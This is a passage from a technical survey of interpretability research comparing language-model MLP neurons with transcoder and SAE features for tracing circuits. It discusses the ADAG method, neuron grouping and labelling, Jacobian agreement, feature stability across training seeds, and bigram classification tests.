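Descriptions also tend to focus on the words next to where a neuron is active. To test how much this leaves out, Arora and colleagues in *ADAG* took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, found the passages in which each was most active, and used gradients to trace the activation back to individual tokens. The eight preceding tokens accounted for the activation well only in the first three layers. A neuron's effects can also appear much later in the text. More than half the time, the layer 0 neuron that contributed most to a predicted token was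 at an earlier position than the one where the model made the prediction. So neither the words around a neuron's activation nor the next word it promotes is a reliable guide to its role.

### Two input directions for each neuron

A gated neuron needs two descriptions, one for each sign of its activation. The activation is $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u$, where $g$ and $u$ are the dot products of the input $x$ with the neuron's weight vectors $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{up}}$. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in Gemma 3 4B, strong activations usually have a positive $g$, while $u$ is positive about as often as negative. A strong activation therefore usually has the same sign as $u$.

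When $g$ is large, $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$ is close to $g$ itself and the activation is close to the product $gu$. Its gradient with respect to the input is then

$$\nabla_x(gu) = u\,w_{\text{gate}} + g\,w_{\text{up}}.$$

The gradient points along $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ when $u$ is about equal to $g$, and along $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$ when $u$ is about equal to $-g$. Shabalin and Piotrowski call these directions the neuron's effective encoders, because they play the same role as the encoder direction of a transcoder feature. Inputs that make the neuron strongly negative have a positive $g$ and a negative $u$. Since the gradient points towards higher activations, these inputs lie in the opposite direction, along $w_{\text{gate}} - w_{\text{up}}$.

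The approximation works best when the two dot products are similar in size. For $g = 2$ and $u = 1.5$, the exact gradient is $1.64\,w_{\text{gate}} + 1.76\,w_{\text{up}}$, which points almost exactly along the sum. For $g = 4$ and $u = 1$, it is $1.05\,w_{\text{gate}} + 3.93\,w_{\text{up}}$. If the two rows are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine similarity between this gradient and the sum is only 0.87. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. When the researchers averaged the gradient over strong activations for each of 300 neurons, the directions roughly matched the prediction.

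The two signs can respond to unrelated things because their input directions are nearly perpendicular. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute this to the rows $w_{\text{up}}$ and $w_{\text{gate}}$ being nearly perpendicular themselves, but

$$(w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}})\cdot(w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}) = \lVert w_{\text{up}}\rVert^2 - \lVert w_{\text{gate}}\rVert^2,$$

so what matters is that the rows have similar lengths.

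Some neurons seem polysemantic only because a single description has to cover both their positive and negative activations. Neuron 12056 of layer 19, from Llama's agreement circuit, activates negatively on plural subjects and positively on forms of "can", presumably including "podem". If each sign has its own description, a researcher can use the one that matches the sign of the activation on the prompt. But separate descriptions don't help when activations of one sign have several meanings.

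### Sorting excerpts by neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested whether a neuron's activations have a recognisable theme, without requiring a description of it. In each trial, Claude Haiku 4.5 saw ten excerpts in which one unit was active and ten in which another was, then had to match a further excerpt to one of the two units. Guessing would be right half the time. The units were either neurons split by sign or transcoder features, and they ran 500 trials for each set-up.

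They chose the ten excerpts in two ways. When they used the excerpts with the strongest activations, neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B did about as well as transcoder features. When they divided each unit's excerpts into ten equal groups by activation strength and took one from each group, neurons did noticeably worse than transcoder features.

The test is fairly lenient. If a neuron responds to both "red" and "transparent", the judge can easily distinguish it from one that responds to commas. A good score therefore doesn't show that a neuron has only one meaning, even at its strongest activations. The lower score over the full range is clearer evidence, because the judge failed to find a common theme more often for neurons than for transcoder features.

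The good result for strong activations applies to a neuron in a circuit if it is near the top of its range on the prompt under study. Attribution doesn't guarantee this, because a neuron with a modest activation can have a high score if its gradient is large. Researchers could check by comparing each neuron's activation on the prompt with its activations in ordinary text. They would then know which neurons in the circuit they can label with some confidence.

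### Three neurons for "red"

If one neuron has several meanings, the other neurons active at the same time may show which one applies. Shabalin and Piotrowski illustrate this with a prompt that asks Gemma 3 4B to translate "красное", a Russian word for "red". The model predicts "red", but the researchers found no dedicated "red" neuron in the layer 22 part of the circuit. They found three neurons with broader meanings:

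| Neuron | Activation on the prompt | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| 7405 | 8.00 | Various colours and the word "color" |
| 5039 | 5.31 | "Red", "transparent" and words to do with visibility |
| 10102 | 1.40 | Similar-sounding words such as "red", "ted" and "teddy" |

"Red" fits all three descriptions, while "blue" fits only the first, "transparent" only the second and "teddy" only the third. Together, the descriptions are therefore much more specific than any one of them alone, as with the overlapping rules for arithmetic.

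The researchers also trained a transcoder on this layer, and some of its features had their strongest activations only on "red". The output direction of one such feature had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with that of neuron 5039, and 0.85 with a weighted sum of four neurons' output directions. The largest weights were 0.68 for neuron 5039 and 0.38 for neuron 7405. The feature seems to combine a neuron that responds to "red" among other things with one that responds to colours. But transcoders don't always separate a neuron's meanings. One from Google's public collection had a feature that copied neuron 5039, including its response to "transparent".

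Shabalin and Piotrowski call this weak evidence. Their ablations and the circuit's edges support a role for neurons 5039 and 7405 in predicting "red", but neuron 10102's role is less clear. The evidence also comes from a single prompt, and the researchers already knew which concept to look for. With an unfamiliar circuit, someone would have to work out which of many possible overlaps matters.

A larger test suggests that the idea isn't limited to "red". For 50 random neurons, the researchers used k-means, a standard clustering method that needs no transcoder, to group the strongest activations into 16 clusters according to which other neurons in the layer were active. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched an excerpt to the right one of two clusters 93% of the time when it saw other excerpts from them. When it instead saw excerpts for the four other neurons most closely associated with each cluster, it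 was right 76% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The other neurons therefore carry information about which meaning applies, but often not enough to identify it.

### How ADAG groups and describes neurons

The circuit for the Dallas question has 257 neurons, which makes it hard to read them in combination by hand. *ADAG* (Arora et al., April 2026) automates this work in four stages. The first stage uses RelP to trace a neuron circuit for each prompt in a dataset.

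The second stage computes an attribution profile for every neuron in each circuit. It consists of two lists, one for the neuron's inputs and one for its outputs:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = x_i\cdot\frac{\partial v}{\partial x_i},\qquad \mathrm{Contrib}_j = v\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial v}.$$

Here $v$ is the neuron's activation, $x_i$ is the input vector of token $i$, and $y_j$ is one of the highest logits. The first list gives each token's contribution to the neuron, and the second gives the neuron's contribution to each possible answer. If a neuron's activation comes mostly from "Dallas" and the neuron raises the logits for "Texas" and "Austin", its profile describes this role even if the neuron is most active on something else in ordinary text.

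The third stage groups neurons with similar profiles into supernodes. For each prompt, the program computes the cosine similarity $a$ between two neurons' input lists and the similarity $c$ between their output lists. It sets negative values to zero and combines the two with a harmonic mean:

$$s = \frac{2ac}{a + c}.$$

The harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are high. With $a = 0.9$ and $c = 0.1$, it is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. If two neurons respond to the same tokens but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, $c$ is negative and their combined similarity is zero. If two such neurons were in the same group, their effects would partly cancel during steering. The program averages $s$ over all prompts whose circuits contain both neurons, then uses spectral clustering to group the neurons so that similarity is high within groups and low between them.

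In the last stage, language models describe each group's average profile. The explainer and simulator from Choi and colleagues write and score descriptions of the inputs. Claude Haiku 4.5 does the same for the outputs, proposing descriptions from the contributions and then trying to predict the contributions from each description alone. The program keeps the best-scoring description of each kind, and Claude Opus 4.6 condenses the two into a short label such as "Dallas Texas".

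This approach addresses the problem with the addition neurons because the labels come from what neurons do in the task. Without being given patterns to look for, ADAG found one group that is active when a sum is even and labelled it "correct even operand sums". Another group is active for sums near 40 and near 140, and ADAG labelled it "sums near 42". That label is about addition, but it leaves out the sums near 140.

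### How good are the groups and labels?

Arora and colleagues compared several clustering methods on the 50 questions about state capitals. With 64 groups, their method put almost no pairs of neurons with completely opposite effects in the same group. Ordinary k-means on the combined profiles did so for 10.3% of pairs, and its groups were much less even in size.

The groups are not very distinct. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1 and compares a neuron's similarity to its own group with its similarity to the nearest other group. Their method scored 0.19, compared with 0.02 for k-means. Another variant scored 0.27 but produced less even groups and more opposite pairs. All these measures use the same profiles the program used to form the groups, so they can't show whether the groups correspond to separate steps in the model's computation.

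To test the descriptions, Arora and colleagues used eight groups of neurons that they had put together by hand for the Dallas question. A human expert and the language models described each group from the same information, and the simulators scored both. The scores are correlations, so 1 is a perfect prediction:

| Group | Inputs, model | Inputs, human | Outputs, model | Outputs, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
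| Dallas | 0.941 | 0.784 | 0.946 | 0.610 |
| Texas | 0.871 | 0.925 | 0.997 | 0.951 |
| State | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.810 | 0.477 |
| Capital | 0.928 | 0.907 | 0.828 | 0.792 |
| Location | 0.771 | 0.618 | 0.739 | 0.579 |
| Say a capital | 0.797 | 0.853 | 0.727 | 0.518 |
| Say a location | 0.465 | 0.545 | 0.846 | 0.656 |
| Say Austin | 0.437 | 0.665 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Mean | 0.774 | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.648 |

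The models did about as well as the expert on inputs and clearly better on outputs. But the comparison favours the models, because their scores are for the best of 20 descriptions, chosen by the same measure, while the expert apparently wrote only one per group. In a separate test, raising the number of candidates from 5 to 20 improved the models' input scores substantially. A language model may also work better with descriptions written by another language model than with a person's. The models did worst on the inputs of "say Austin", a group close to the final answer.

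A description with a good score isn't necessarily readable, and many of the published input descriptions are garbled. The one for the "Dallas Texas" group includes the phrase "hard drinks", which has nothing to do with the questions, and another begins with the nonsense word "mustacheardownloader". For neurons in later layers, the input profile also omits more than half of the attribution, which goes to the marker at the beginning of the text that ADAG ignores.

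The short labels are unstable too. The paper lists the groups for the capitals questions twice, often with different labels for the same group. Group 36 is "Los Angeles California" in one list and "state tokens" in the other, and group 0 is "western state capitals" in one and "Montana capitals" in the other. Readers who saw different lists could form quite different ideas of the circuit.

Interventions can show whether a label fits, as they did for the "Dallas Texas" group. When the researchers repeated the analysis on Qwen3 32B, a larger model, one group got the label "Sacramento S-capitals". When they set this group to zero on the Dallas question, the probability of "Austin" was 1.0%, compared with almost 100% under most other interventions. In their paper's text, Arora and colleagues call this a broad group for capitals, which fits the result much better than the label does.

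ADAG also requires the researcher to choose the number of groups, which Arora and colleagues set to 64 for the capitals and 256 for addition. The researcher's choice of prompts also affects the grouping, because two neurons that never appear in the same circuit get a similarity of zero. A neuron for Utah and one for Mississippi may do the same job in different questions, but ADAG has no direct basis for grouping them. This may be why many of the 64 groups concern a single state, whereas the hand-made groups include a general one for "state".

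The researchers also applied ADAG to prompts that lead Llama to give harmful medical advice. Steering some of the groups of neurons they found changed how often the model gave such advice, so the method can find influential neurons in a less clearly defined task. However, the paper labels one of these groups "urgent medication reminders" in its results and "medical pronouns" in its text, and Arora and colleagues think the group is responsible for following instructions in general.

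## What does a learned replacement model add?

A researcher with a good transcoder can skip some of this grouping and labelling, because transcoder features are usually easier to interpret individually than neurons. Whether this justifies training the transcoder and accepting its reconstruction errors depends on how much it contains beyond the neurons it imitates. Researchers have measured this in different ways and got quite different answers.

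### Keeping only the most active neurons

Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders, ordinary per-layer transcoders, and the model's own neurons. They made the neurons sparse by setting every activation below a threshold to zero, and tried a range of thresholds. They measured how well each substitute reproduced the MLP outputs, how many units were active per token, and how well a language model could interpret the units. Cross-layer transcoders did best on every measure, and both kinds of transcoder did much better than neurons at any threshold.

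Arora and colleagues object that this changes two things at once. To find out what transcoders add, they argue, one should keep the gradient-based tracing and replace only the transcoder features with neurons. A threshold on activations can discard neurons that tracing would find. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of 4 logits per unit, and another has an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0.1. The first contributes about 2 logits and the second 0.5, but an activation threshold of 1 keeps only the second. Taken literally, the threshold also removes every negative activation, and in a gated layer about half of the strong activations would be negative.

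The objection is mostly right. Ameisen and colleagues did trace graphs through neurons, but only through those above an activation threshold. They set the threshold so that the neurons were about as interpretable as the features of their smallest transcoders. Their result shows that the most active neurons are a poor substitute for a whole MLP layer, but not how well neurons chosen by attribution would do. Arora and colleagues only partly answer that question, because their own measurements compare neurons with SAEs and not with transcoders.

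The two groups disagree less than this exchange suggests. Ameisen and colleagues write that the same steps could yield useful insights with MLP neurons. They prefer cross-layer transcoders because they find the resulting circuits smaller and easier to interpret, and because the transcoders need training only once, after which a researcher can trace any number of circuits.

### Neurons on a benchmark for SAEs

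Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, took a different approach. They treated the neurons as if they were the features of an SAE and scored them on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. They tested all neurons, and also a sparse version that kept only the ten largest activations on each token. These are some of the results for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

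| Test | SAE | Transcoder | All neurons | Top 10 neurons | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1.000 | 0.160 | 1.000 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Sparse probing | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Removing spurious correlations | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |

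Sparse probing tests whether a few units are enough to recognise a property such as sentiment. The interpretability score rates automatic descriptions of the units. The last test checks whether two properties that usually occur together, such as gender and profession, are represented by separate units. All neurons together explain all of the variance because they are the original layer.

Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs and transcoders have only a limited advantage over neurons, but their results for random weights make this less convincing. A network with random weights scores 0.798 on sparse probing, only 0.029 below the trained model's neurons, and the SAE scores 0.019 above those neurons. A test that barely separates a trained model from an untrained one can't show that two good methods are equivalent. The near-zero absorption score has the same problem, since random weights score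 almost as well. Random weights do score near zero on removing spurious correlations, and the SAE does about four times as well as the neurons there, although Ye and colleagues warn that this test is unstable.

One author also inspected 50 units of each kind without knowing where they came from, and could make sense of 14 neurons, 18 neurons from the sparse version, 15 SAE features and 27 transcoder features. Most of the transcoder's lead came from units that respond to surface patterns, such as a particular word. For broader concepts, the counts were 8, 9, 9 and 11, in the same order. One person's judgement of 50 units of each kind isn't much evidence, but it suggests that the readable units transcoders add mainly respond to individual words.

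Finally, Ye and colleagues compared the directions in which transcoder features and neurons write to the residual stream. Of the 16,384 transcoder features, 66% had a cosine similarity below 0.3 with every neuron, and only 3.2% had a similarity above 0.9 with at least one neuron. The unmatched features might be simpler parts of what the neurons do, or they might be artifacts of the transcoder. Ye and colleagues say their analysis can't distinguish these possibilities. Shabalin and Piotrowski start from roughly this question.

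### Running the model on a few dozen neurons per layer

Shabalin and Piotrowski first tested neurons as a full substitute for the MLP. On every token, they kept the $k$ neurons with the largest activations of either sign, with $k$ between 32 and 128, and set the rest to zero. They judged the result in two ways. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures reconstruction, which is how closely the substitute's output $\hat m$ matches the true MLP output $m$:

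$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert m - \hat m\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert m - \bar m\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar m$ is the average output. A perfect copy scores 0, and a substitute that always outputs the average scores 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead compares the next-token probabilities $p$ of the original model with the probabilities $q$ of the model that runs on the substitute:

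$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q) = \sum_t p_t \ln\frac{p_t}{q_t}.$$

The KL divergence is 0 if the two models' predictions are identical. If the original gives "red" 80% and "blue" 20%, and the other model gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.19.

The two measures can disagree because later layers don't use every part of an MLP's output equally. Suppose the true output is (10, 1), measured from the average, and only the second coordinate affects the next word. A substitute that outputs (10, 0) leaves 1% of the variance unexplained but loses the only part that affects the prediction, while one that outputs (6, 1) leaves 16% unexplained and still predicts the same word.

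Without training, the top neurons were a bad substitute. In Gemma 3 4B, the KL divergence was high and the FVU was above 1, so a constant output would have been more accurate. Shabalin and Piotrowski think this is partly because Gemma 3 normalises the MLP's output. When most neurons are missing, the normalisation presumably amplifies what remains.

They then trained one linear map per layer to correct the output:

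$$\hat m = W_{\mathrm{recon}}\,W_{\mathrm{down}}\,\mathrm{top}_k(h) + b.$$

The map starts as the identity. Each neuron still has a single output direction, but it differs from the original one. For Gemma 3 4B, the map has about 6.6 million entries per layer, roughly 1/200 of the weights in a transcoder with 262,144 features. With the map, KL divergence fell below that of transcoders, in this model and in others. Reconstruction was still worse than with transcoders.

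Adding a second linear path directly from the layer's input improved reconstruction but not the KL divergence. The paper is inconsistent about how far this closes the gap between neurons and transcoders. In the main text, transcoders reconstruct better, but in an appendix they fall between the neurons without the extra path and those with it. Either way, the extra path carries information that doesn't pass through any of the selected neurons, so it doesn't help explain what they do.

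Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that part of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without mattering to the model's behaviour. But the comparison isn't quite even, because they trained the linear map to reduce the KL divergence, on which the neurons did better, as well as the FVU. Transcoders are normally trained only to reconstruct outputs sparsely. Giving the transcoders the same short training would show how much of the neurons' advantage comes from it.

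This test also differs from the ones used for neuron circuits. A circuit for verb agreement has to preserve one choice between two words, while a replacement for the MLP layers has to preserve everything the model does on every token, with neurons selected by activation and not by their effect on an output. The circuit tests set the other neurons to their means, whereas this test sets them to zero and needs the trained constant $b$ to restore the average. The poor result without training therefore doesn't contradict the agreement circuit of 200 neurons, and the good KL result with training doesn't show that other circuits are small.

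Most graphs of transcoder features don't undergo the full test either, because researchers build them using a replacement model with the reconstruction errors added back. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* calls this a local replacement model. Attribution to neurons runs on the original model, so there are no reconstruction errors to correct.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

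When Shabalin and Piotrowski drew graphs of the same prompts with transcoder features and with neurons, many of the nodes looked alike. To count similar pairs, they compared each feature's input direction with a neuron's effective encoder for either sign of its activation, and the feature's output direction with the neuron's column in the down projection. They call a feature a neuron feature if both cosine similarities with the same neuron are above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7. These features form a distinct cluster in most transcoders, so the threshold isn't arbitrary.

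The table shows eight of the 13 publicly available transcoders they examined. The columns for two-thirds depth describe a single layer and use a threshold of 0.6, while the averages over each half of the model use 0.7.

| Model | Share of all features, two-thirds depth | Share of activity, two-thirds depth | Share of activity, first half | Share of activity, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 27% | 48% |
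| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% | 24% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (cross-layer) | 13.0% | 38.0% | 10% | 25% |

Neuron features are a minority of the features but account for much of the activity, because on average they are active more than ten times as often as the others. The paper claims that they make up over half of the activity in late layers. This holds for ten of the 13 transcoders at two-thirds depth, but for seven when the stricter threshold is used and the share is averaged over the second half of the layers. Measured that second way, the share ranges from 14% to 59% across the 13 transcoders.

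Neuron features are also common among the nodes of attribution graphs. In the last third of the layers, they make up about 40% or more of the nodes for nearly every transcoder tested, and 56 to 61% for Gemma 3 4B, whether the graph keeps 10 or 100 features per token. Many of the units near the model's answer were therefore available without training a transcoder.

Neuron features aren't exact copies of their neurons, however. If a neuron counts as active when it is among the 32 strongest in its layer, the typical neuron feature is active only about a third as often as its neuron. This selectivity can be useful when the neuron's weaker activations have other meanings. The feature and its neuron also rank differently within the layer. When the feature is the most active feature, its neuron ranks about 12th among the neurons, and when the feature ranks 32nd, its neuron ranks around 250th. Shabalin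 and Piotrowski estimate that a graph limited to the top 64 to 256 neurons per layer has only about an even chance of including the neuron behind an active feature.

The number of neuron features also depends on how the transcoder is initialized. Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized some transcoders' encoders along neuron directions, with a little noise, and then trained them as usual. The share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%. These transcoders reached the same loss faster and had fewer features that were never active. Training mostly left the features where they started, so a low count of neuron features in an ordinary transcoder may reflect its random initialization as much as the language model itself.

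### Do the remaining features match the model?

A replacement can produce similar outputs to the original without working in the same way. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed this by training small gated MLPs to imitate an MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B. A replacement with an eighth of the neurons still explained about 85% of the variance, but fewer than 1% of the original neurons had a close counterpart in it. Even a replacement with as many neurons as the original layer reproduced only 73% of that layer's neurons. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a transcoder's features correspond to steps in the model's computation.

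Their main test of this uses the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how each coordinate of the MLP's output responds to a small change in each coordinate of its input. It matters for circuits because attribution relies on derivatives of this kind. For the MLP and the transcoder, it can be written as

$$J_{\mathrm{MLP}}(x) = \sum_i w_{\mathrm{down}}^{(i)}\,(\nabla_x h_i)^{\top}, \qquad J_{\mathrm{TC}}(x) = \sum_{f\ \mathrm{active}} \mathbf{d}_f\,\mathbf{e}_f^{\top}.$$

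Each neuron $i$ adds one term to the sum on the left, and each active feature $f$, with decoder $\mathbf{d}_f$ and encoder $\mathbf{e}_f$, adds one to the sum on the right. Agreement is measured as the cosine similarity between the two matrices, each flattened into a vector.

In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and its neuron features alone, but about 0.05 for all its other features together. In other layers and in the 12B and 27B models, the other features generally reached about 0.1, except in the last few layers, where they scored higher. In late layers, the top-$k$ neurons, without any trained correction, scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders.

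The neurons have an advantage because their terms come directly from the matrix they are compared with. But the test isn't biased against features that combine a few neurons. Suppose two neurons contribute equally, with perpendicular input directions $e_1$ and $e_2$ and perpendicular output directions $d_1$ and $d_2$, all of unit length, so that $J = d_1e_1^{\top} + d_2e_2^{\top}$. A feature that copies one neuron has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ with $J$. A feature that reads $(e_1 + e_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and writes $(d_1 + d_2)/\sqrt{2}$ also scores 0.71. If the remaining features were just useful combinations of neurons, they should have scored much higher than 0.05.

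The low score is therefore good evidence that most of these features don't describe how the MLP responds to small changes. The features might still predict the effects of larger changes, such as removing a whole concept from the input. Shabalin and Piotrowski state that they tested only first-order agreement, not agreement under interventions.

### Which features come back after retraining?

A feature that corresponds to something in the model should reappear in a transcoder trained from a different random seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders, differing only in random seed, on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a single feature in the other transcoder.

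| Features in the transcoder | Shared between seeds | Neuron features | Both | Activity from shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

Nearly all the neuron features reappear, and they make up more than half of the shared features except in the largest transcoder. Widening the transcoder from 256,000 features to a million added only 1,600 shared features. Most of the activity in these transcoders comes from features that a second run wouldn't reproduce, which is a reason to be wary of circuit diagrams built from them.

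These figures are for TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of features active per token. The results differ for JumpReLU transcoders, which give each feature its own activation threshold and include Google's Gemma Scope transcoders. A JumpReLU transcoder with about 262,000 features had 13,000 neuron features, about as many as before, but 67,000 features that reappeared with another seed, so at least 54,000 reproducible features were not neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski report this in an appendix and list it among their limitations, but it contradicts the general claim in their abstract that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP.

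Part of the difference may come from how far the features move during training. In the TopK transcoder, the encoders of neuron features ended up almost perpendicular to their random starting directions, while the other features kept a median similarity of 0.48. Keeping this similarity makes it harder for the other features to pass the test for shared features. If an encoder keeps a similarity $c$ to its starting direction in both runs, and everything else it learned is identical, the similarity between the two encoders is about $1 - c^2$. For $c = 0.6$, that is 0.64, too low to count as shared. Since these features' similarities to their starting directions were spread almost evenly over the range, a large minority would have failed however well the learned parts agreed. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most of the active features had moved far from their starting directions.

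Tens of thousands of features reappear in transcoders trained from different random initializations, so they don't result from one particular initialization. No one has yet explained these features in terms of single neurons. Their reappearance doesn't prove that the model uses them, because two transcoders trained on the same text may both learn a feature for a common phrase.

### Counting characters in a line

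A case study on line breaks shows how a known result looks in both descriptions. Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that were most active at particular distances from the start of a line, such as around the fortieth character. Together, these features help the model predict when a fixed-width line is about to end.

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the same thing in Gemma 3 4B. They wrapped passages of *Pride and Prejudice* into lines of 30 to 80 characters and recorded how active each unit was at each character position. In layer 20, they picked the eight transcoder features with the cleanest peaks. Seven followed the activity curve of a single neuron, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.98, and most of these were also neuron features by their weights. The eighth had a broader peak. Hundreds of neurons had similar curves, but none had a matching encoder.

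The choice of features and layer matters a good deal here. Across all 34 layers, 142 features passed a looser test for a peak, and only 27 of them were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider the looser test too permissive because it admits any feature with a single bump. They chose layer 20 because the model's representation of character position only takes on a clear shape from about layer 18. But they note that changing this representation affects line breaks more strongly in layers 0 to 5, and that ablating the later neurons reduces accuracy only slightly. The case shows that the late features and neurons carry the same information, but it doesn't show that the neurons explain how the model breaks lines.

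The match between features and neurons for addition has better causal support, because ablating either of them there greatly reduced accuracy.

### Word pairs and the early layers

Transcoders showed their clearest advantage in a test that at first seemed to favour neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski used 113 classification tasks, such as recognising a language or a sentiment, and trained a simple classifier on the single most relevant unit for each task and layer. In Gemma 3 4B, neurons had a mean AUROC of 0.877 and transcoder features 0.849. Neurons did better on 70 tasks and transcoders on 18, with the rest tied. Neurons also did better in the other models.

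The tasks where transcoders did consistently better involved bigrams, pairs of consecutive words such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore built a larger test with 1,500 bigrams. For each bigram, half the examples contained both words and half contained only one, so a unit that responds to "security" alone wouldn't do well. They tested the first six layers, where a model has to combine neighbouring words.

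In layer 0 of Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron had a mean AUROC of 0.891 and the best transcoder feature 0.988. With eight units, the figures were 0.991 and 0.996, so eight neurons together carry nearly all the information, but one neuron doesn't. Neurons and transcoder features differ much more in the text that activates each chosen unit most strongly. The transcoder feature's strongest example contained the bigram for 75.6% of the bigrams, compared with close to 0% for neurons.

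Both results can be true because the classifier only has to separate one pair of words from similar examples. A neuron that responds to "social security", chemical names and dates could do this quite well, although its strongest activation would probably be on a date. This matters to someone reading a circuit because a transcoder can represent "social security" as one node with an obvious label, whereas the neurons would give several nodes, none labeled with the phrase. The transcoder also has many more units, with 262,144 features per layer. Each layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units after splitting by sign, which is far too few to give every common phrase its own unit.

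A transcoder's usefulness depends on how it is trained. For Qwen 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski used a version that learned to reconstruct the output from small parts of the dictionary as well as the whole. Its chosen features matched the bigram 21.7% of the time, against 0.6% for neurons. Features from an ordinary TopK transcoder for the same model matched it only 2.6% of the time, though the transcoder's classification scores were similar. They attribute most of this gap to how training shapes the features. They are also unsure whether the original model treats a bigram as a unit or the transcoder creates that unit because the phrase is common in text.

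Bigrams are part of a wider difference between early and late layers. In the first third of the layers, neuron features made up at most about a third of the nodes in attribution graphs, and in most transcoders the share fell further when the graph kept only the most influential nodes. The early part of a transcoder graph therefore contains mostly units with no single-neuron equivalent. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest this may be because early neurons have more unrelated meanings, which gives a transcoder more to separate. They say transcoders may be the better choice for studying early layers or very specific concepts.

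A lack of matching neurons doesn't by itself make the transcoder's version correct. In early layers too, the features without a neuron counterpart had a similarity of only about 0.1 with the MLP's Jacobian. A bigram feature can be a good label for the input text without accurately describing how the layer processes it. A sensible check would be to find a bigram feature in a circuit, locate the few neurons that together distinguish the same bigram, and ablate them in the original model.

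### More complete and shorter graphs

Transcoders also did better on one measure of whole graphs. The replacement score of an attribution graph is the share of the influence on the output that one can trace back to the input words without passing through an error term. To compute it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these scaled edges, the total influence over paths of every length is

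$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

Suppose the output gets 60% of its input from one feature and 40% from error terms, and the feature gets half of its own input from the prompt's words and half from error terms. Then 30% of the influence on the output (0.6 × 0.5) comes from the words, so the replacement score is 0.3.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared scores on 30 short passages in which the model correctly predicted a rare next token. With 10 to 100 active units per token, about as many as a person could work with, graphs of Gemma Scope features scored higher than graphs of the same number of neurons, but graphs of TopK transcoder features did not. All the neurons together would score a perfect 1.0, so the features' advantage is that they explain more with fewer units. If some features stand for small groups of neurons, as in the "red" example, a single feature node could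 replace several neuron nodes.

The old objection applies to this comparison too, because it appears to use the most active neurons rather than those with the highest attribution scores. The result is still relevant for anyone who needs a small graph today, since a suitable transcoder for the Gemma models already exists. But it doesn't show how small a neuron graph could be if the nodes were chosen by attribution score.

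Cross-layer transcoders also shorten the paths in a circuit, which neurons can't easily do. For an analogy about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders. Much of the difference comes from features that repeat across layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from ordinary transcoders had a path through seven features that all stood for Copenhagen, each strengthening the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in layer 1 that write directly to all the later layers. A circuit of neurons has to include every such step unless someone groups the neurons afterwards.

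The shorter path can leave out steps that the original model takes. In the same example, a Copenhagen feature activated a Denmark feature, and the two then reinforced each other across layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this, and Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model works this way, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to it. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a related pattern in two cross-layer transcoders, though they call the result preliminary. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less its encoder resembled that of any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93.

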